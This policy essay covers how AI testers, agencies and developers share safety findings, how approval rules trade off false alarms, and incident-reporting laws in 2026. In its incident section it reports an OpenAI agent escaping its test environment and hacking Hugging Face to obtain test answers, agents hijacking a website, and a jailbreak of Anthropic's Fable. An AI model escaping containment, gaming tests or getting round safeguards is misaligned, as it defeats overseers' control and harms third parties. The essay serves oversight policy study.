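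The calculation counts each body as one holder of information, but the number of people with access may matter more. After 2001, the US State Department made many of its diplomatic cables available to other agencies on a classified network that hundreds of thousands of people could use. Chelsea Manning, a junior Army intelligence analyst in Iraq who had no part in most of the diplomacy the cables described, copied about 250,000 of them and gave them to WikiLeaks, which began publishing them in November 2010.

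The government then reversed some of the earlier sharing. The State Department cut the network's access to its cable database but kept sending cables directly to the agencies that needed them. The Defense Department restricted the use of removable discs and drives on classified computers. In 2011 President Obama ordered agencies to monitor their classified networks better and set up a task force on insider threats. These measures suggest a middle course between secrecy and open access, in which an agency sends each report to named people who have a use for it and records who opens it.

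Lerner gives another reason to keep some barriers, which is that they limit how much a double agent can betray. He also points out that while Congress was removing walls between intelligence agencies, it was building them between companies and their accountants. The accountants of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, had become too close to its managers. Like intelligence agencies, AI testers need to pass on what they find. But like accountants, they may lose their independence if they work too closely with developers, and two testers who exchange notes too early may start looking in the same places.

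### What one AI overseer can tell another

AI testers get most of their information from developers, under conditions the developers helped to write, and private evaluators usually sign non-disclosure agreements. If an evaluator found the same flaw in two companies' models, its agreements might forbid it to tell either company about the other, or to tell a regulator about both. The only organisation that knew the flaw was shared would then be unable to use that knowledge.

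Government testers also face limits on what they can share. American law makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. This helps protect companies from officials passing their methods to competitors, and probably makes them more willing to share unreleased models. But another tester may need details of a model's design or training to reproduce a result.

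| Channel | What can pass | What is likely to stay behind |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and private evaluator | Findings go to the developer, and to the public if the agreement allows | Trade secrets and unpublished findings |
| Developer and CAISSI | Models and test results, which CAISSI can discuss with other American agencies | Company secrets, and results from classified tests |
| CAISSI and UK AISI | Methods, joint tests and agreed results | Classified material, and anything a developer has shown to only one of them in confidence |
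| NSA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | Classified warnings | Details that the NSA does not want to share, and most of what the centre could tell the public |
| EU AI Office and national authorities | Information about models that the authorities need to supervise products | Information that the office may not share outside the EU without a confidentiality arrangement |
| One developer and another | Results of tests on each other's models | Commercial plans, and methods that give a company an advantage |

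Classifying tests can also keep information from the developer. An official who knows how nuclear weapons work can judge whether a model's answer is dangerous, but may be unable to tell the developer what was wrong with it. In 2025 Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear weapons, partly solved this problem. The agency's experts tested Anthropic's models and gave the company a list of signs that a conversation might be dangerous. Anthropic used the list to build a filter without learning the secrets behind it, but could not check whether the list left out something important.

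The British and American institutes signed an agreement in 2024 to develop tests together, share information and explore staff exchanges. Their joint assessment of Kimi K3 shows that this arrangement can work quickly. That case was legally easy because both institutes could test the Chinese model without an American company's permission. When a developer gives an unreleased model to one institute in confidence, the other may need separate consent to see the model or the detailed results.

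Developers can also inform one another directly. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* describes how, in 2025, OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested four OpenAI models. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned with safety goals than its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse in simulations. A company has little commercial reason to praise a rival's model, so the favourable result is especially believable. However, the companies chose what to test and publish, and no regulator could require them to repeat the exercise.

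Foreign governments had very unequal access to restricted American models in 2026. UK AISI saw almost every major Western model, with some interruptions, while EU governments had much less information. In the spring, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was very good at finding flaws in computer systems. According to Politico's reporting, as summarized in Serbian in Kurir's *AMERIKANCI DRŽE EVROPSKU UNIJU "U MRAKU"*, Europeans could do little in response except try to interpret partial information from the United States.

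The EU's legal powers are of limited help because a developer's duties under the AI Act mainly concern models on the EU market, and a danger may first appear in a model that a company is still testing in California. The EU's legal right to access therefore did not reliably cover the models that worried it most. Britain did have access, though it had no legal right to it.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

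On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that keeps online messages, payments and passwords private. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which NIST chose to withstand future quantum computers.

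By then a good many organisations already knew something. The news had travelled roughly as follows.

- **From the summer:** Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, as VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported.
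- **By early December:** Some large technology companies had received briefings. Gongora, in *Digital security*, notes that the head of Cloudflare, which protects a large number of websites, said AI companies had briefed him but that he could not yet give details.
- **2 December:** The NSA and two other American agencies told the public that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use. The NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to the new standards.
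- **3 December:** Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. It had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. The EU and Germany's cybersecurity agency responded to the American warning the same day.
- **5 December:** OpenAI and Anthropic identified themselves as the discoverers.

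The agencies and companies did not name the affected algorithms. OpenAI and Anthropic also withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries, after consulting the government on what to disclose and when.

Anthropic had been more open about findings that seemed less dangerous. In July 2026 its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher, neither of which affected a system in use. On 30 November the company published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind some post-quantum standards. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), it had first shown the work to outside cryptographers and the government. Outsiders could check both results, but not the discoveries behind the December warning.

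The chain worked in important respects. Developers looked for the danger before releasing their models, told the government and gave defenders time to prepare. Because several companies reported to the same agencies, officials could see that the progress was not limited to one laboratory, and that researchers in other countries were therefore more likely to match it. A body that dealt with only one developer would have had less reason to hurry.

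The public could also act without knowing the secret, since whoever runs a bank's computers needs to know which standard to adopt but not the mathematics of the attack. But withholding the names of the algorithms made it hard to decide what to replace first. Cloudflare's chief advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two very common methods, was affected. Press reports summarised by Sabah's *NSA’dan OpenAI ve Anthropic’e şifreleme molası talebi* (2026) said RSA-2048, a widely used version of RSA, was not at immediate risk. In its guidance, the NSA told operators to remove several older methods but did not say that anyone had broken them.

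Deadlines also differed. OpenAI and Anthropic brought forward their own move to the new standards to the first half of 2027. Britain's centre, which had received the classified warning, kept its target of the end of 2030 for the most important systems. The companies may have known more or had fewer old machines to replace. A hospital or bank without access to the secret could not tell which example to follow.

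European governments were in a similar position. Their officials had to estimate the risk and calm the public without reliable information, according to a Politico report summarised by Kurir. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer, expected Europe to receive the essential facts late. An EU spokesman still said that Europe shared the American assessment, according to Bangla Mirror's *Europe calls to beef up cybersecurity against AI, quantum threats* (2026). If he was relying on the same partial information, his agreement gave that assessment little independent support.

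The NSA's role is the most awkward part of the chain because the agency both protects American communications and breaks foreign codes, so it may want a weakness closed in one place and left open in another. In 2013, for example, NIST advised people to stop using one of its own standards for generating random numbers after leaked documents suggested that the NSA had deliberately weakened it. Nothing in the December reports shows that the NSA delayed this warning for its own purposes, and VandeHei found that it went public sooner than the companies expected. Telling the Commerce Department's centre as well was still a useful precaution, because the centre belongs to NIST, which writes the standards.

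The NSA also asked the companies to pause the research, and accounts differ on whether they did. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all paused such work. VandeHei thought it was unclear whether all of them had. The joint statement defended continued testing, which the news agency AFP took to mean that the two companies that issued it were still running tests (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat*, 2026).

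Intelligence officials worried that China could steal the companies' research, and a pause in research would leave less to steal. The companies replied that adversaries could make the same discoveries themselves, in which case a pause would leave defenders ignorant of what was coming. Both dangers are real, and an outsider who does not know how close foreign researchers are to the same discoveries cannot say which is greater.

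### Ways to get findings through

A common report form is the cheapest improvement. Since 1999, software companies have used a shared catalogue that gives each security flaw its own number, so that two organisations can tell whether they are discussing the same one. An equivalent for AI could record the model's exact version, the method, the settings, the result and whether the tester had relied on somebody else's data. Officials would then be less likely to mistake three reports from one source for three separate findings. Because a form works best for problems its designers expected, it would also need space for testers to describe anything unusual.

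A legal duty to pass on serious findings would deal with officials who withhold them. It would have to override non-disclosure agreements, at least for reports to a named authority. It should also require the recipient to acknowledge the report. In January 2000, people inside the CIA could read the mistaken claim that the FBI had Mihdhar's documents. If nobody could have closed the file until the FBI confirmed receipt, the mistake might have been exposed within days.

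A duty to report every serious finding to a regulator could lead developers to give voluntary testers less access, and testers might report everything to protect themselves. *How to Do It?* recounts that the Commission saw such over-reporting after 2001, when officials circulated "practically every reported threat, however dubious", sometimes as far as the president. A threshold for what counts as serious would help, but testers would have to apply it before they knew what other bodies had found, so weak signs that matter only in combination could fall below it. A separate, less urgent channel could collect those signs for weekly or monthly review.

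Testers can also share a conclusion without sharing the model or the secret details behind it. The 9/11 Commission wanted intelligence reports to begin with a version that many people could read, and to keep the details of sources separate. An AI institute could do the same by telling its foreign counterparts that a model can carry out a certain kind of attack, how confident it is and which defences work. The counterparts could protect their networks without receiving the model. But they would have to trust the institute's finding, so their agreement would not count as a second check. For the most serious findings, one other body should be able to repeat the test, even if the rest receive only the conclusion.

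Seconding staff to another organisation can overcome problems that reporting forms don't anticipate, because people learn whom to ring and what to ask. In January 2000, an FBI officer on secondment to the CIA tried to report a future hijacker's visa to the FBI, but he needed the CIA's permission to send the message and did not get it. In August 2001, another FBI officer on secondment there discovered that the hijackers had entered the United States, after reviewing old cables in her spare time. Secondment would have worked better if the officers had been free to report urgent dangers to their own bureau and had been given time to look for them.

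AI institutes could adopt both conditions when they exchange staff. A small institute might still struggle to spare anyone, and an employee who spends years with a host may come to share its blind spots. Hungary has proposed a stronger version, in which frontier laboratories would have to accept independent evaluators on their premises, according to Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*. These evaluators could learn of a dangerous result before the company decided whether to announce it. They would need an employer other than the laboratory and the right to report to a government without the laboratory's consent.

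Security clearances would let officials discuss classified dangers with company researchers, who could then check whether their own models had the capability that worried the government. According to Faisal, the NSA is considering requiring clearances for sensitive code-breaking work in the AI industry, and is also considering a right to see significant findings first. But the clearance requirement would shut out many foreign and academic cryptographers, who are among the people most likely to notice a mistake. And if the NSA saw significant findings first, it would decide when other defenders heard of them, even though it has its own uses for secret weaknesses.

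## False alarms, scarce experts and repeated reporting

Anyone who tests a safe model may wrongly call it dangerous, so adding testers sends officials more false alarms as well as more real warnings. The harm from false alarms depends on what officials do when testers disagree. Extra bodies also cost money, compete for the same specialists and may ask developers for the same information.

### Adding an approval or adding a veto

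The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The night before, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets had advised against launching in cold weather, but managers overruled them. *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (Heimann, 1993) applies Landau's work on redundancy to NASA and extends it to cover two kinds of error, launching a shuttle that will fail and holding back one that would have flown safely.

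How an extra office affects these errors depends on how the agency connects its offices. If they are in series, every office must approve a launch, so one more office makes a disaster less likely and a needless delay more likely. If they are in parallel, approval from any one office is enough, so one more makes a disaster more likely. The spare parts in Landau's airliner work in parallel because their purpose is to keep the plane flying, but safety offices connected that way would give a bad launch extra chances of approval.

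In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1985) calculated how approval rules affect which business projects go ahead. Suppose two reviewers each approve a given project with probability p. The project goes ahead with probability p(2 − p) if either reviewer can approve it alone, and p<sup>2</sup> if both must approve it. Letting either reviewer approve therefore lets through more good projects and more bad ones than requiring both.

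They called the arrangement with independent approvals a polyarchy and the one that requires every approval a hierarchy. They showed that a polyarchy in which any member can veto a project gives the same results as a hierarchy. If three AI institutes could each block a release, a model would need approval from all three, as it would in a chain of command, even though the arrangement would look decentralised.

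### Three testers and one hundred models

Suppose three independent bodies test every model. Each detects 80 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of safe ones. If one alarm is enough to stop a release, the chances of stopping a dangerous model and a safe one are

1 − 0.2<sup>3</sup> = 99.2% and 1 − 0.9<sup>3</sup> = 27.1%

If all three bodies must raise the alarm, the chances are

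0.8<sup>3</sup> = 51.2% and 0.1<sup>3</sup> = 0.1%

A majority rule stops a release when at least two bodies object:

3 × 0.8<sup>2</sup> × 0.2 + 0.8<sup>3</sup> = 89.6% and 3 × 0.1<sup>2</sup> × 0.9 + 0.1<sup>3</sup> = 2.8%

The table applies these rates to 100 models, of which five are dangerous.

| Rule for stopping a release | Dangerous models stopped | Dangerous models released | Safe models stopped |
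|---|---|---|---|
| One body tests alone | 4.0 | 1.0 | 9.5 |
| Any one of three objects | 4.96 | 0.04 | 25.7 |
| At least two of three object | 4.48 | 0.52 | 2.7 |
| All three object | 2.56 | 2.44 | 0.1 |

If any one of the three bodies can stop a release, almost no dangerous model gets through, but about five in six of the models stopped are safe. If all three must object, the public is less protected than with a single body. If two must object, fewer dangerous models get through and fewer safe ones are stopped than with a single body, but more testing is needed.

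Sah and Stiglitz suggest looking at the projects on which reviewers disagree. Here, those are the models to which only one body objects. On average they include 0.48 dangerous models and 23 safe ones, so stopping them all is worthwhile only if releasing a dangerous model is at least 48 times as bad as stopping a safe one. The ratio is probably far higher for a model that might help someone start a pandemic, but it may be lower for one that might write more persuasive spam. Officials could therefore let one alarm stop a release for some risks and require two for others. They could also reduce the harm from false alarms by ordering a two-week delay for another test instead of a ban.

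A rule that works for three bodies may not suit ten. If each of ten bodies could stop a release on its own, they would together stop 65 percent of safe models. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) found that as a committee grows, the best number of approvals to require generally rises, but by less than the number of new members. Governments that keep adding bodies should therefore eventually require more than one objection to stop a release.

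In these models, reviewers communicate only a yes or a no. AI testers can also show their evidence, which changes how officials should treat a disagreement. If one tester demonstrates a working attack, clean reports from two others are no reason to doubt it, and officials can have someone repeat the attack. Voting makes more sense for matters of judgement, such as whether a model behaved well only because it recognised the test. The figures also depend on reviewers making independent errors, which AI testers may not do.

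### Testers adjust to the rule

Testers who know how officials will use their findings may change how readily they raise an alarm. In their 1985 paper, Sah and Stiglitz calculated that reviewers should approve projects more readily when somebody else will check them than when one approval is final. By the same reasoning, if one alarm can stop a release, each AI tester should require stronger evidence before raising one. Requiring stronger evidence may improve the combined result, even though it can make the testers look lax.

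For example, suppose testers give each model a danger score, and the scores of safe and dangerous models form two bell curves of equal width. To bring their combined false-alarm rate down from 27 to 10 percent, three testers would each have to cut their own rate from 10 to about 3.5 percent. Each would then detect only 62 percent of dangerous models, but almost 95 percent would be detected by at least one of the three. A single tester with a 10 percent false-alarm rate would detect 80 percent.

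The testers have to know the rule in advance. If they raised their standards in this way and officials then waited for two objections, the three bodies would stop only about 68 percent of dangerous models, fewer than one body would stop alone.

### How many tests and how many experts

Sah and Stiglitz also pointed out that two organisations with the same approval rule can require very different amounts of work. A committee in which every member reviews every project does more work than a chain of reviewers who stop once the outcome is certain. The next table shows how many tests our three bodies would need for 100 models.

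| Rule for stopping a release | Every body tests every model | Bodies test in turn and stop when the outcome is certain |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three objects | 300 | 264 |
| At least two of three object | 300 | 219 |
| All three object | 300 | 118 |

Under the majority rule, the third body would test only the roughly 19 models on which the other two disagreed. This would save more than a quarter of the work without changing the results. But testing one after another takes longer, which matters to a developer waiting to release a product.

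False alarms take up experts' time. Suppose developers submit 100 models a year and four specialists need a month to check each model that the rule stops. If one objection is enough to stop a model, checking the safe models that it stops would occupy nearly nine people full time, compared with about one under the majority rule. The EU's model-evaluation unit had only 36 people when it began enforcing the AI Act. Specialists who find that most alarms are false may also check them less carefully and so dismiss a real one.

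No affordable number of testers would remove every error. In theory, unreliable components can form a completely reliable system, but Sah (1991) notes that this takes an infinite number of them, which to an economist means an infinite cost.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Advocates of consolidation often compare one large body with several small ones that cost the same in total. A simple model shows what their argument depends on. Suppose a body that spends B million dollars on testing detects a danger with probability

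1 − e<sup>−kB</sup>

where k measures how much each million dollars achieves. Each additional million finds less than the one before. If n independent bodies share the money equally, each misses the danger with probability e<sup>−kB/n</sup>. The chance that all of them miss is that number multiplied by itself n times, which is e<sup>−kB</sup>, exactly the chance that the single body misses. In this model, dividing the money neither helps nor hurts.

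Real bodies also have fixed costs, such as secure computers, managers, and lawyers to negotiate access. If each body has a fixed cost of F, only B − nF is left for testing, and the chance of detection becomes

1 − e<sup>−k(B − nF)</sup>

The third column of the table uses this formula with k = 0.02 per million dollars, a total budget of $100 million and a fixed cost of $10 million per body. The last column assumes that returns diminish faster, so the exponent grows with the square root of each body's testing money instead of the money itself. Its rate is set so that a single body does equally well in both columns.

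| Number of bodies | Money left for testing | Detection in the simple model | Detection if returns diminish faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90 million | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | $80 million | 80% | 91% |
| 3 | $70 million | 75% | 94% |
| 5 | $50 million | 63% | 95% |

In the simple model, fixed costs make one body the best choice. If returns diminish faster, five bodies do best, even though they spend half the budget on fixed costs. A sixth would make the result slightly worse.

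Once a team had found most of what one method could find, returns from that method would diminish quickly. A single body that ran two methods would avoid this and pay only one set of fixed costs, if its managers kept both going.

In the model, money is the only limit, but governments can't train experienced testers as quickly as they can fund them. If three bodies competed for the same people and pushed up salaries until each dollar bought a sixth less testing, their chance of detection in the simple model would fall from 75 to 69 percent. Nobody has published an estimate of k for an AI institute, so a government cannot use the table to decide how many bodies to fund. The government would first need to find out how much more its existing testers would discover with another $10 million.

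### Forty-five rules on cyber incidents

Several authorities have been asking for similar reports for longer in cybersecurity than in AI. In 2023 the US Department of Homeland Security counted 52 federal rules, in force or proposed, on reporting cyber incidents, according to the law-firm alert *DHS Calls for Critical Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting* (2023). Federal News Network reported that 45 were already in force.

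After consulting the leaders of 33 departments and agencies, the department proposed a common definition of a reportable incident, a common form and a 72-hour deadline (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2023, *Federal Report Proposes Harmonization of Divergent Cyber Incident Reporting Regimes*). In 2024 GAO reported that the department had made four recommendations to agencies and three proposals to Congress on duplicate rules, and was hiring staff to review and share reports. GAO thought these steps could help if the government carried them out well.

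Progress has been slow. A 2022 law required the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the same department, to create a general reporting duty for critical infrastructure such as power, transport and hospitals. Companies would report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024, and companies complained that it overlapped with existing duties. CISA sent the final version to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and the review was still under way on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026).

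The rule will probably take effect in early 2027. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) explains that a company may not have to report to CISA if it has already reported to another federal agency that has an agreement to share reports with CISA. How much repeated reporting this prevents will depend on how many agencies sign such agreements. Other reporting duties will continue. For example, according to Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*, defence contractors with security clearances must report to the Department of War within 72 hours, and listed companies must tell the Securities and Exchange Commission within four days of deciding that an incident meets its threshold.

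The count of 45 overstates the burden on any one organisation, because a hospital does not have to follow rules written for defence contractors. Some of the reports overlap but serve different purposes. Investors want to know whether an attack has damaged a company, while CISA wants to warn the next target. Asking for the same facts in different words is harder to defend, since it takes up the time of staff who may still be trying to stop the attack.

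In November 2026 CISA added standard terms for attackers' techniques to its voluntary reporting form. Analysts can now compare reports more easily and may notice that two incidents are connected. This would be valuable even if companies saved no time and the number of reports stayed the same.

### One AI incident under three laws

On 9 July 2026 an OpenAI agent was taking a test of its ability to exploit software flaws. It used a previously unknown flaw to get out of its test environment and onto the internet, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. It was looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agent's actions, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*.

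California's and the EU's reporting duties were in force in December 2026, while New York's was due to begin on 1 January 2027.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, an office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
| What triggers it | Discovery of a "critical safety incident" | A critical safety incident, or facts that make one reasonable to believe | A "serious incident" |
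| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an authority such as the police | 24 hours, to an authority such as the police | No separate deadline in hours |

The Hugging Face attack probably fell below California's threshold for reporting, which is high, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In September Governor Gavin Newsom asked two state agencies how to extend the reporting duty to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", with recommendations due by 16 November. OpenAI had also asked for the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

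California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state did not need a report to sue, but a lawsuit four months later came too late to warn other developers to check their own test environments.

From January, New York will require developers to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it occurred, even if they have not finished investigating. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) adds that developers can amend their reports later, which matters because early reports are more likely to be wrong. Large developers that fail to report can face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

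New York's threshold might also exclude an attack like the one on Hugging Face. The law mainly concerns risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model that evades its developer's control counts towards such a risk only if the way it does so makes catastrophe materially more likely, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). An official could argue that a model able to break out and attack another company meets that test, but the developer could point out that the model was only looking for exam answers.

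OpenAI told the European Commission about the Hugging Face attack before making it public, and Anthropic did the same with three break-ins by its models, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (The Indian Express). The Commission later found this voluntary information inadequate and demanded more. Lawyers disagree over whether the companies had a duty to report, because the AI Act generally exempts pre-market testing. A Commission official argued that the Act can apply if a model escapes and affects the market. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents might not be.

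OpenAI handled two other incidents differently. It sent the Commission a report on agents that had taken over a German programmers' website in the spring and made more than 15,000 edits, according to Bénin Web TV's *OpenAI : l'UE reçoit un rapport sur un site allemand détourné*. In September, a few days after Reuters revealed the takeover, the Commission confirmed that it had received the report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) reported that the AI Office knew of the other incident, known as RubyGems, and was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report. The Commission had published a standard reporting form in November 2025, but a form does not help a company decide whether an incident is serious enough to report.

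If a developer discovers an incident on 4 January 2027 that both American laws cover, it must tell New York by 7 January but can wait until 19 January to tell California. If somebody's life is in immediate danger, the developer must also notify an authority within 24 hours. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) notes that in New York this does not replace the 72-hour report. Illinois will have a similar law, with independent audits, from the start of 2027.

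A developer might then have to report one incident to four authorities. This is a modest burden for companies with revenue in the billions, but it would be heavier for smaller developers that train models above the threshold. In 2026 the larger problem was that an AI system could break into another company without clearly triggering a reporting requirement in California, where the system's developer is based.

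Repeated reports also don't guarantee that officials will compare them. California must limit access to reports about models used inside a company to staff with a specific need to know, according to the text of the law published by Counsel Stack. Its Office of Emergency Services must send legislators an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, with the first due on 1 January 2027, as the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* records. An annual report is too slow to warn another state about an attack in progress.

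### Would one federal rule mean fewer reports?

The Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws. An executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge them, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that some state laws conflict with federal rules. Neither action was a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out. There was still no comprehensive federal AI law in early December, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

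The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would have stopped states from imposing new incident reporting, audit and risk transparency duties on AI developers. On 19 November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, released a summary of a revised version that would preserve stronger state laws. The full text had not appeared by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

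The revised bill would set a minimum standard but might not reduce paperwork, because a developer could have to report to both the federal government and any state with a stricter rule. A state could avoid this duplication by accepting a report made under another law. The law firm Davis Polk notes that New York's office can already approve federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reporting. If it did, a developer could satisfy both authorities with one procedure, and New York would keep its own power to enforce.

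At a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade group, said that inconsistent state laws are especially costly for small businesses. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, replied that states can try different approaches and give Congress examples to build on. He opposed even a three-year ban on state rules, which he called "a lifetime in AI". Fiefia's argument is stronger for the content of the rules than for report forms, because experiments with content can be informative, while little can be learned from differences in how forms are worded.

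Schruers's group estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, because the group assumes companies would adopt AI faster. The estimate is therefore almost no evidence of what it costs to send several authorities the same incident report.

### What auditors count as savings

GAO's annual reports on duplication are the fullest American record of what overlap costs. By 2025, GAO credited action on its recommendations since 2011 with about $725 billion in savings and extra revenue. That total includes gains from changes unrelated to duplication, such as better revenue collection, so it does not measure what the government would save by merging agencies.

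Counting programmes can show auditors where to look for waste. Doran notes that the federal government had 47 programmes for employment and job training, but that count does not show how many people would have gone without help with only one programme. A researcher could at least find out who applied for job training and who got work, whereas AI overseers have no list of the dangers they missed.

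In the budget model, a merger can save the same amount of money whether or not it reduces detection. Suppose a government merges the three bodies in the earlier table and keeps the $20 million saved on fixed costs. The merged body has the same $70 million for testing as the three had together. In the simple model, it also detects the same 75 percent of dangers. If returns diminish faster, detection falls from 94 to 80 percent. An auditor looking only at spending would record a $20 million saving in both cases. To learn whether detection had fallen, the auditor would have to plant the same faults in models given to the three bodies and to the merged body, then compare how many each arrangement found.

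## The United States in 2026 as a test case

At the start of 2026, the main federal body testing frontier AI was CAISI, a small office within NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute. By December, the NSA, the Treasury, the cybersecurity agency CISA and several White House offices also helped oversee the models. Between those dates, officials had to decide whether to take a leading model off the market.

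### The testing centre before June

The centre opened under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its latest name, CAISSI, reflects Trump's attempt to rebrand AI as "super intelligence" (AP, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

Transformer reported in July that the centre was widely thought to have some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI. The White House nevertheless removed its new director, Collin Burns, in April after four days in the job. Transformer attributed his removal partly to the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic, where Burns had worked. Anthropic had also fallen out with the Pentagon over mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to The AZB's *Anthropic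 Export Controls*.

At about the same time, as Channel NewsAsia reported in October, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. In May, the Commerce Department removed without explanation the part of its website that described the centre's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft.

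### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. The order does not mention CAISI, and it mentions NIST once, in a list of advisers.

| Task | In charge | Advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model" | Treasury, NSA and CISA together | National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, NIST and others |
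| Decide whether a model is above the threshold | NSA director | National Cyber Director, science adviser, CISA and others |
| Design a voluntary system of early access | Treasury, NSA and CISA together | National Cyber Director, science adviser, NIST and others |
| Form a clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury | National Cyber Director, NSA, CISA |

Under the voluntary system, a developer can ask whether a model counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners. The order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence or approval for new models.

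The clearinghouse handles flaws in ordinary software, which AI has made much easier to find. Banks, software companies and agencies that scan the same program may all report the same flaw or interfere with one another's work. The Treasury's job is to coordinate the scanning, confirm the flaws and help decide which patches go out first. The third position recommends this kind of coordinator, but the order creates none for findings about the AI models themselves.

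The choice of agencies makes some sense. The NSA knows how skilled attackers work and can run classified tests, CISA defends civilian networks, and the Treasury deals with the banks that attackers often target. Transformer objects that the order sidelines the government's best model testers, and that no official or company has a legal duty to listen to them. The order is also narrow, because its threshold depends only on cyber capabilities. A model would not be covered just because it could help someone make a biological weapon or could escape its operators' control.

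The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies other gaps. Dangers could go unexamined if major developers declined to take part, if the criteria were too narrow or if the review was too short. The order did not define a covered frontier model and provided no new money. The Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. It was also unclear which organisations should do the technical work, such as building the test. If the government collected sensitive details of many models in its own systems, those systems would become a target for spies and criminals.

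### The restriction of Mythos and Fable

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government stopped two models by other means. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was exceptionally good at exploiting software flaws, and Fable 5 was a version of it with extra safeguards for public use. A researcher at Amazon, which also develops models, reported a jailbreak (a way around Fable's safeguards). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the report to officials, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

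On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the company switched the models off for everyone because it could not reliably check its users' nationality. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

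The severity of the jailbreak is still disputed. Anthropic called it simple and said other public models had similar weaknesses. At least one security researcher who saw the work considered it defensive research. One anonymous source said officials also feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, but Anthropic said nobody had raised this with the company. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the vulnerabilities (Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

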